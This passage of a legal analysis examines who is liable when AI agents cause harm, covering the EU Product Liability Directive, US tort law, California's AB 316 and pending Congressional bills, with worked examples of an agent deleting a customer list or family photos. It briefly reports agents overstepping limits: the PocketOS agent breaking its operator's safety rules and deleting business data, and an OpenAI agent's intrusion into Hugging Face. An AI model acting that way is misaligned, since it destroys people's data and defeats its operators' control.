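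### Google's own statements

In June 2026, a German court ruled that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own statements. On this view, Google is responsible for what its system generates, even though a user's query triggers each summary.

The two decisions do not conflict, because the German case concerned responsibility for content and the Ninth Circuit case concerned entry into a computer. But in both products, a person makes a short request and a company's model determines what to produce. The German court treated the resulting summary as Google's own, while the Ninth Circuit treated the resulting visit to Amazon as the user's. If a court applied the German court's reasoning to Comet, each instruction to click would be Perplexity's own, even though the user's browser carried it out.

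For the supplier in the customer-list example, that difference could decide whether there is a company worth suing. If responsibility depends on who produced the output, the supplier could blame the provider whose model wrote the mistaken order, whether the agent was hosted or split. If it depends on whose computer made the connection, the supplier could blame the provider only when the agent was hosted. With a fully local agent, the operator's computer both produces the order and sends it, so the company that published the model would be hard to hold responsible under either approach.

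## How does EU product liability treat hosted and downloaded agents?

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the claim does not depend on whether the user or the provider acted. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the PLD, expressly extends this strict liability to software. It covers both hosted and local agents, but where an agent runs affects how long its provider remains liable and how much the provider can blame on the user. The PLD compensates only individuals and excludes nearly all business losses.

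### Start date and national laws

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products that reached the EU market after 9 December. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so an agent released on 9 December falls under the new rules. Older products stay under a directive from 1985. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

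The release date of software that changes every few weeks is hard to determine. Under the PLD, an update that amounts to a "substantial modification" creates a new product when the change is made. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also change or increase the danger. An update that unexpectedly let a research assistant place orders would probably qualify, but a security patch would not. An agent released in 2025 could therefore come under the PLD through a later update.

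A directive requires each member state to change its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. By then at least four of the 27 states were ready, and probably a few more, because Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in the summer.

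The delays matter because consumers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must read existing national law in line with the PLD as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it.

### A product on a laptop or in the cloud

According to the PLD's recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as a subscription service. This includes AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and a local session of Claude Code would both be products, and so would a free plan, because the PLD covers free supply in the course of business.

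Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The publisher of a downloadable model might argue that its weights are information too, because a weights file does nothing until another program runs it. That argument seems weak, because the recitals describe software as able to cause damage through its execution, which fits a model better than it fits an e-book. No court has yet applied the distinction to weights.

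A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent may therefore be defective if it deletes files nobody mentioned, but not merely because it writes dull emails. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so terms stating that an agent's actions may not work as intended would not be a complete defence. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including a user's lack of concentration. For example, a manufacturer should expect that someone who has approved forty harmless commands may not read the forty-first.

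Under the recitals, a manufacturer of software that learns or acquires new features is also liable for harm caused by unexpected behaviour that its design made possible. This does not make every mistake a defect. The PLD sets no acceptable error rate, and providers will argue that everybody knows AI models make errors. A claimant would probably do better to focus on a missing safeguard, such as a confirmation before a permanent deletion, because a court can judge that without deciding how often a model may misread "tidy".

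### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The PLD removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorizes components and modifications, or if it can supply updates, whether or not it owns the computer the product runs on.

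A hosted agent's provider can change the model and the harness at any time, so it keeps control up to the moment of the accident. The provider of a split agent has much the same control. Anthropic can update Claude Code on a user's laptop, and it runs the remote model that every step depends on. Under the PLD, a digital service is a "related service" if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals cite live traffic data in a navigation system as an example, and a remote model fits the definition at least as well. If a change to the model made the agent more likely to delete files, Anthropic could be liable for that defect even if the program on the laptop had not changed.

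It is less clear whether a company that publishes a model for download retains control of it. The company cannot alter a copy on a user's computer, but it can publish a corrected version, and the definition of control requires only the ability to supply updates. On a literal reading, almost any publisher still in business would have control. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if the owner was offered the update and did not install it. A court might therefore hold a commercial publisher liable for damage caused by a dangerous flaw it left unfixed, but not for damage that occurred because a user did not install the fix.

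The PLD does not require anyone to issue updates, but it makes the lack of a necessary update harder to excuse. An old version is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a provider that releases a safer model is not admitting that the previous one was unsafe.

Control also affects the date as of which courts judge a product's safety. If the manufacturer keeps control after release, that date is when its control ends, so the provider of a hosted agent has to keep up with rising safety expectations. Broadly the same date applies to the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A provider that still controls its agent in 2029 could hardly rely on what researchers knew in 2027. In Finland it could not use the defence at all, according to a survey of draft national laws by the law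 firm Covington (2025, last updated August 2026).

### Agents with several makers

If a startup sells a household agent that calls another company's model, the startup is the manufacturer of the agent and the model provider is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so an injured consumer can claim the whole loss from either.

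The model provider has a defence if it proves that the defect was due to the startup's design or instructions. It could reasonably use this defence if, for instance, the startup had removed the step that asks before deleting. The startup has no matching defence, because it is liable for the components it chose as well as for its own work. A small software company can also get the business that uses its component to waive any claim for repayment, but the waiver does not affect the consumer.

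The result may differ if the user picks the model. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. A company that sells a harness able to run any model might therefore not be responsible for a model the customer downloaded and connected. The customer would then have to claim from the model's publisher, if the PLD covers that publisher.

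Many of these companies are outside the EU, in which case the consumer can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's appointed EU representative. If someone downloads an agent directly from a foreign server, there may be neither, and the consumer would then have to enforce a good claim abroad.

### Free software and paid products built on it

The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. OpenClaw appears to qualify, because a charitable foundation looks after it and sells nothing. Under the recitals, supply by a nonprofit is presumed to be non-commercial, but it becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

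An open-weight model from a company is harder to classify. Alibaba gives away some Qwen models but also sells cloud services, and the free models can bring in paying customers. Supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. Januschewsky, who works in communications, is not certain of the answer but thinks that the business context matters more than the price. That seems the better reading for a company that uses a free model to promote a paid one. The licence also matters because the exclusion is for software that people may freely use, modify and redistribute, and some open-weight licences restrict these freedoms.

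If a business builds a paid agent on OpenClaw, the business is liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own. OpenClaw's developers are not liable, because they never placed a product on the market. This division is sensible because the business earns the money and can test the code before selling it. The rule could also affect AWS, which rents out servers with OpenClaw already installed and so could be said to supply the software commercially. AWS would answer that it sells a server and that the customer configures the agent, and the PLD does not settle which view is correct.

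An operator can also take on a manufacturer's liability. This applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially. Januschewsky gives the example of someone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and sells it to customers, but thinks that merely using an agent inside a business does not make the user liable as a manufacturer.

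An operator that retrains a downloaded model to remove its confirmation requests, and then uses it to run services for the public, is closer to being treated as a manufacturer. The PLD's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, so the operator could be liable even if it sold no software. Switching off approvals in Claude Code is less likely to make an operator a manufacturer, since Anthropic built that option and should have foreseen its use. The problem hardly arises with a hosted agent, because the operator cannot change the model and has little access to the harness. An operator that runs everything locally can rebuild the agent, and may take over its maker's liability by doing so.

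### What the PLD compensates

The PLD gives a claim only to natural persons, or to those who take over or bring their claims, such as an insurer that has already paid. It also limits the kinds of damage:

| Loss | Example with an agent | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Agent turns off a heater and a resident falls ill | Yes |
| Private property, or property with mixed use | Pipes freeze and flood a home with an office in it | Yes |
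| Property used only for professional purposes | The same flood destroys a workshop's machines | No |
| Private data | Agent deletes family photographs | Yes |
| Data used partly or wholly for professional purposes | Agent deletes a freelancer's client list | No |
| Pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property or data) | Agent books the wrong flight | No |
| Privacy infringement | Agent emails a medical letter to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |

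The PLD limits claims for data more strictly than claims for property. If an agent ruined a laptop that its owner used for both work and family life, the owner could claim for the laptop. But the PLD doesn't cover a contact list used for both clients and friends, even if most of the names are friends. The recitals justify this exclusion by the risk of too many lawsuits. That reason is practical rather than principled, and the exclusion removes protection for mixed-use data, which probably makes up much of what agents work on.

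In the customer-list example, the operator's $60,000 claim and the supplier's $40,000 claim both fail, whether the agent was hosted or downloaded and even if it was plainly defective. If the operator is a company, it cannot claim because it is not a natural person. If it is a sole trader, the owner is a natural person but used the list for work, so the sales lost as a result of losing the list are not recoverable either. The supplier is also a business, and its loss is purely economic.

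The PLD would have been little help in the incidents of 2026 either, even if it had been in force and European law had applied. PocketOS lost business data and the stranger on the gym waitlist lost a place in a queue, and the PLD covers neither loss. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The claims most likely to succeed under the PLD arise from accidents at home, which would rarely reach the news.

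### A consumer's lost photographs

Suppose that in 2027 a consumer in Germany asks an agent released that January to free up space on a laptop. The agent deletes twelve years of family photographs. There is no backup, and a specialist charges €800 to recover about half of them. Until now, people who lost photographs because an app deleted them often had no effective claim against its maker, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026).

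Under the PLD the consumer can claim the €800, because compensation includes the cost of restoring data. The old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies, and national law may not cap the total. If a free backup had existed, there might have been no material loss to compensate. The PLD leaves compensation for non-material loss, such as the sentimental value of the permanently lost photographs, to national law. German law normally awards it for harm to a person, such as bodily injury, and not for lost belongings. The consumer would therefore probably recover the specialist's bill but nothing for the photographs' sentimental value.

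A provider cannot contract out of this liability. Anthropic's European consumer terms would limit its liability to €120 for someone who pays €20 a month, but that limit would not apply to a claim under the PLD, so the consumer could recover all €800. That is still a small claim for a lawyer to take on, though EU law also lets consumer organizations bring representative actions for many people at once.

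The provider can still argue that the consumer was partly at fault. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's carelessness contributed to the damage, for example because they failed to install a safety update. The provider of a local agent has more grounds for this argument, because the consumer may have given the agent access to the whole disk, switched off the approval prompts or ignored an update. A hosted agent works within limits set by its provider, which also updates it. A missing backup could be held against either user, although many people do not keep one and a manufacturer ought to know that.

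A third party's conduct does not reduce the provider's liability to the consumer. If a hacker had used a weakness in the agent to delete the photographs, or a storage service had failed to ask for confirmation, the provider of a defective agent would still owe the full amount. It could then try to recover a share from the other party.

### Proving a defect inside a model

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult without access to the provider's information. Under the PLD, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

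The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes every photograph when told to remove duplicates is fairly similar. If the user told it to "clear out what I don't need", the provider has a much stronger argument that the agent did not obviously malfunction. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

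A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product is likely defective, that the defect likely caused the damage, or both, depending on which is difficult to prove. The recitals give having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty, and claimants can establish the difficulty without explaining the system's characteristics. The provider can rebut all these presumptions. They make a claim against the provider of an opaque model realistic, but an unexplained deletion does not always count as a defect.

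The provider can also ask for the consumer's evidence, including settings and saved conversations, if it shows that it needs them for its defence. A provider of a hosted or split agent may have records of the session. The publisher of a downloaded model has none and could disclose only things like its own test results, so the best evidence for both sides may be on the consumer's laptop.

The details will vary between member states, although the PLD is meant to provide the same level of protection everywhere. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. According to Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents from information it already has, while Finland's only lets them decide how the defendant presents existing evidence. A Danish claimant might therefore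 get a readable timeline of what the agent did, while a Finnish claimant might get only the raw logs in a clearer format.

### What national law has to cover

The PLD leaves contract law and national fault law in place, and businesses must rely on those. To recover its $60,000, the operator must look mostly to its contract with its provider, subject to the limits on liability already described. The supplier has no such contract, so it needs a fault-based claim against either the operator or a company behind the agent.

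In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims of that kind easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

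In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover AI testing and development too. That would fill a gap, since the PLD is poorly suited to accidents during tests. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties for providers and deployers, and a regulator's power to enforce those duties does not by itself compensate the supplier.

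The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have decided which losses count, so the supplier's chances of compensation would still have varied between countries. In France, anyone whose fault causes a loss must in principle compensate it, even if the loss is purely financial. In Germany, the general rule on negligence protects interests such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, so a claim for $40,000 would usually fail unless the supplier could rely on a contract or a more specific law. These national rules apply whether the agent ran in the cloud or on the operator's laptop.

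## When are the makers of an agent liable under US tort law?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the PLD, so someone harmed by an agent has to rely mainly on state tort law. It offers two main claims against the agent's makers: product liability, if the agent counts as a product and was defective, and negligence, if the makers were careless. Both are better suited to injuries and damaged property than to the lost data and lost money that agents usually cause.

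### Is an agent a product?

American judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of state law published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics. The Restatement on product liability covers "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out, but an agent is not tangible, whether it is hosted or run locally.

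A downloaded program fits this definition more easily than a hosted one. The customer receives a copy and keeps it, as they would a power tool, and courts have long treated packaged software as goods in contract disputes. A company that hosts a program runs the software itself and sells customers access to it. Companies have therefore called hosted software a service, and a claim over a bad service normally requires proof of carelessness. Social media companies made this argument when users sued them over compulsive use, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

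The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily for months, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

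On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about faults in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it contained (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). It held that a publisher was not strictly liable for a mushroom guide whose errors had poisoned two readers, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested that faulty software might be one.

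People could download Character.AI or use it in a browser, and Conway's holding does not distinguish between the two. If other courts follow it, the kind of defect will matter more than where the software runs. Product liability should then cover an agent more easily than a chatbot, because deleting a database does not express an idea. A provider could reply that the command was only text written by a model, but it caused damage because a computer executed it, whether or not anyone read it.

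The ruling has limited weight, however. Conway, a trial judge applying Florida law, had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the reasoning. Chambers treats the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems the way they treat social media, but Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. No US court appears to have decided whether an agent that deletes files or places orders is a product.

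### A deletion without a confirmation step

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In the customer-list example, the agent could have asked for confirmation before deleting anything permanently, or moved the records to a folder the operator could restore them from. The provider would have difficulty arguing that asking for confirmation is impractical, since OpenAI's cloud browser already does so before it makes a payment.

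The provider has a better argument that frequent confirmation requests make an agent less useful. People buy agents to avoid doing each step themselves, and a user who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading them. A claimant can avoid most of this objection by proposing a design in which the agent asks for confirmation only before permanent deletions and outgoing orders.

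If the operator switched off the safer design, the provider would argue that it had offered the design the claimant wanted. The claimant would then have to show that a reasonably designed agent keeps some protection against irreversible actions even when the user has turned off the rest. This dispute is more likely with local agents, which tend to let users remove more of the safeguards.

Some states make the claim easier to prove. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can instead show that the product's design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which helps the claimant when the maker has most of the evidence.

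US courts generally judge a design as it was when the maker sold or distributed the product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that AI systems can change after release, which makes it harder to identify a fixed design. For a downloaded agent, the claimant can reasonably start with the installed version. A hosted agent may have changed several times since the customer signed up, so the claimant first has to find out which version deleted the list.

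Makers can also be sued for failing to warn users about a risk. Frankfurt Kurnit gives the example of a vendor that does not warn businesses that its agent may enter other companies' systems on its own. Such claims will often be weak, because providers already warn customers in general terms that agents make mistakes. But a general warning would be a poor defense if the provider's own tests had shown that the agent tended to delete live databases after a login error. The warning also reaches only the operator, not the supplier. Under the Restatement, a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have avoided the danger through a different design.

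### Negligence, step by step

A negligence claim does not depend on whether the agent is a product. The claimant has to prove four things.

**Duty.** Mukherjee and Chang explain that another Restatement imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats the developers' duty towards users as one of the main issues in *Garcia*. Conway let the negligence claims in that case proceed as well. The supplier in the customer-list example is in a weaker position because it is not a user and suffered no physical harm.

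To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done. Frankfurt Kurnit expects judges to look at how the company tested the agent, monitored it and responded to incidents, and expects the standard to rise as good practice becomes established. Axios notes that the norms are still emerging, which makes it harder to show that a company fell below them.

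Judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that answering a confirmation request takes ten seconds of a user's time, worth about 8 cents at $30 an hour, and could prevent a $60,000 deletion. Omitting the request would then be careless if more than one in 720,000 of the deletions it covered would cause such a loss. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the user reads the request, but under Hand's formula it can be careless to omit a precaution that costs a few cents even if it would rarely prevent a loss.

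**Causation.** The claimant must show that the precaution would probably have prevented the loss, and that the loss was a foreseeable result of leaving it out. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring the connection between their actions and the agent's. They propose that courts use features of the agent as evidence about those people. For example, its safety architecture would help show how much care they took.

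Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to examine how a system works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The deleted list is a less obvious case because "tidy" is more ambiguous than a red light. A clear instruction not to delete anything would make the case much more like Lior's example.

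Causation is also harder to prove when several companies made the agent. In *Garcia*, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway still let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model, and had taken a substantial part in building it into the app. A company that merely sells access to a general model is further removed from the finished product than Google allegedly was. A design claim after an accident like PocketOS's would therefore be easier to bring against Cursor, which wrote the harness, than against Anthropic, unless Anthropic's model itself was defective.

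**Damage.** The claimant must have suffered a loss that the law compensates, and many claims against the makers of agents are likely to fail this requirement.

### Losses that are only money

Most states have some form of the economic-loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses. The rule leaves commercial bargains to contract law and limits how many claims can arise from one mistake.

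*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) shows how strictly courts can limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. A leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

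The rule would probably also bar the supplier from recovering its $40,000 loss from the agent's provider, even if the provider was plainly careless. California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost through the builder's delays, even though the restaurant's landlord had hired the builder. But that builder was working on the restaurant's premises and could easily foresee who would suffer, whereas an agent provider has probably never heard of the supplier.

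The operator's $60,000 claim depends partly on whether its data counts as property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss". A federal court in Arizona had taken a broader view in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), where computers had lost their programming in a power cut. Both cases were about insurance policies, so neither settles the question for tort.

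If the list is property, the operator can argue that the agent damaged the operator's property and that the lost sales resulted from that damage. Otherwise, the operator has only a contract claim. Even if the property argument succeeds, the contract's liability limit might still reduce the operator's recovery to $240.

All of this applies equally to hosted and local agents. It gives makers a financial reason to worry more about an agent that might injure someone than about one that might ruin a small business.

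### A provider that can intervene and a publisher that cannot

Where the agent runs matters more for breach. The provider of a hosted agent can monitor, correct and suspend it. If the provider learns on Monday that an update has made the agent delete databases but leaves it running, a customer whose database it deletes on Thursday has a good argument that the provider was careless. The provider of a split agent can do much the same with the remote model.

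The publisher of a downloadable model has no such control over existing copies. A claimant would have to focus on what the publisher did before release, or on its failure to warn users after learning of a danger. The publisher of a free harness is in a similar position.

| | Hosted provider | Publisher of weights or a free harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Can test the agent and choose safe defaults | Can test its own part and document the risks |
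| After release | Can monitor, patch and suspend | Can announce a danger and publish a corrected version |
| Main difficulty for the claimant | Getting the provider's evidence | Showing that the published version, and not a later change, caused the loss |
| Purely financial loss | Usually not recoverable in tort | Usually not recoverable in tort |

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that compares AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Under it, a low-risk open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified resembles a fox, which nobody owned and people largely tolerated. The model's creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. The proposal is more lenient than ordinary negligence law, which has no general exemption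 for free software. In practice, though, the many later changes would make a claim for ordinary carelessness difficult to prove.

OpenClaw's developers have further protection against a product claim, because the Restatement covers commercial distribution and they sell nothing. The disclaimer in their licence does not bind a third party such as the supplier, who could still sue them for negligence. But a foundation funded by donations may not be able to pay damages.

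A provider that keeps control of its agent therefore exposes itself to more claims than a publisher that gives its software away. This seems to create a bad incentive to give up control, but control also lets the provider prevent accidents and collect evidence that it was careful. Subscription fees are probably also a much stronger reason to keep hosting than tort law is to stop.

### Blaming the agent

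Under California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers model providers, agent providers and operators. The lawsuit over OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face relies on it.

AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it does not make them automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, blame somebody else or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A provider can argue, for example, that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act that way. That argument may rest on much the same evidence as the barred one. AB 316 will matter most when the agent's independence is a defendant's only explanation.

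Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

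That description does not fit the PocketOS accident, in which the agent broke safety rules PocketOS had given it. Brinsa answers that the agent still never exceeded the access it was given. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but it does not identify which people, because PocketOS gave the access, Cursor supplied the guardrails and Anthropic supplied the model.

Ferguson's record suggests that he would not always hold the maker responsible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In his view, a company that sells a tool with lawful uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Brinsa also stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law. Even if the FTC acts on them, private claimants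 cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the supplier would still need a claim under another law.

### The dispute over strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect AI makers to face strict liability under existing law, at least if judges regard the technology as useful to society. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

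The traditional rule for dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, supports Calo's prediction. Under the current Restatement, strict liability applies to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Most agents create little physical risk, and their use is becoming common. An older Restatement also listed an activity's value to the community as a factor for courts to consider, which is close to Calo's point about usefulness.

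The case for strict liability is stronger where reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in that situation. Under negligence, victims bear the loss from accidents that happen despite reasonable care, even though the provider earns money from the activity that caused them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

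Lior told Axios that frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. This view about who should pay is compatible with Calo's point about what a claimant must prove, because a court could hold a lab primarily responsible under ordinary negligence. Lior also thinks that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to the harm. That seems right for an agent like PocketOS's, whose model provider had no say in which passwords were left accessible.

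This dispute matters less for purely financial losses. If courts imposed strict liability but kept the economic-loss rule, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness but would probably still lose the case.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

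Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts the policy's assumption that existing law makes the creators liable. Stanciuc reports that Weil is concerned an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anybody being liable under existing law. That may be too pessimistic where somebody was plainly careless and somebody else was injured. It is closer to the truth for the supplier, whose best claim against the provider may fail even with proof of carelessness.

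Several members of Congress have proposed changes to the law, but none had passed by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and there has been no sign of a vote since.

The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if they had been careful. The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the main obstacle to the claims over the customer list. Developers could not unreasonably limit their liability in their terms, which should rule out a $240 cap on liability for a $60,000 loss.

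However, the bill lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. It does not list companies, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". If the supplier is a company, it might therefore have a recognized loss but no right to sue for it.

The bill would also treat hosted and local agents differently in practice. An operator would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the operator could be liable to the same extent as the developer. A business that uses ChatGPT's cloud browser would face little risk of this, because OpenAI is in California and has money. A business that runs OpenClaw with a Chinese model on its own hardware could be liable as if it had developed both the agent and the model.

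The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in late September 2026, concerns agents specifically. Roll Call described it as upcoming legislation that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had already introduced it. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would apply more easily to an attack like the one on Hugging Face than to an agent that misunderstands a request to tidy a list.

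Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier would gain more from this approach than from Hawley and Murphy's, provided the final text covers financial loss.

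Other proposals would set a general duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft from March that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), so it could threaten AB 316, depending on its wording.

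Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed protecting developers instead. PYMNTS reports that her bill would let them claim immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, but only if the developers publish a model card and key design specifications.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

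## When is the person or business running the agent liable?

The supplier in the customer-list example has a weak claim against the agent's makers, but it has dealt with the operator before, and the wrong instruction came from the operator's login. It could argue that the instruction counts as the operator's own, that the operator is responsible for the agent as an employer is for an employee, or that the operator was careless. The first argument is strongest when an agent places an order. The carelessness argument covers more kinds of accident, but it is harder to win compensation with it. The employee argument meets difficulties at an early stage.

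### Statements and orders that bind the operator

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

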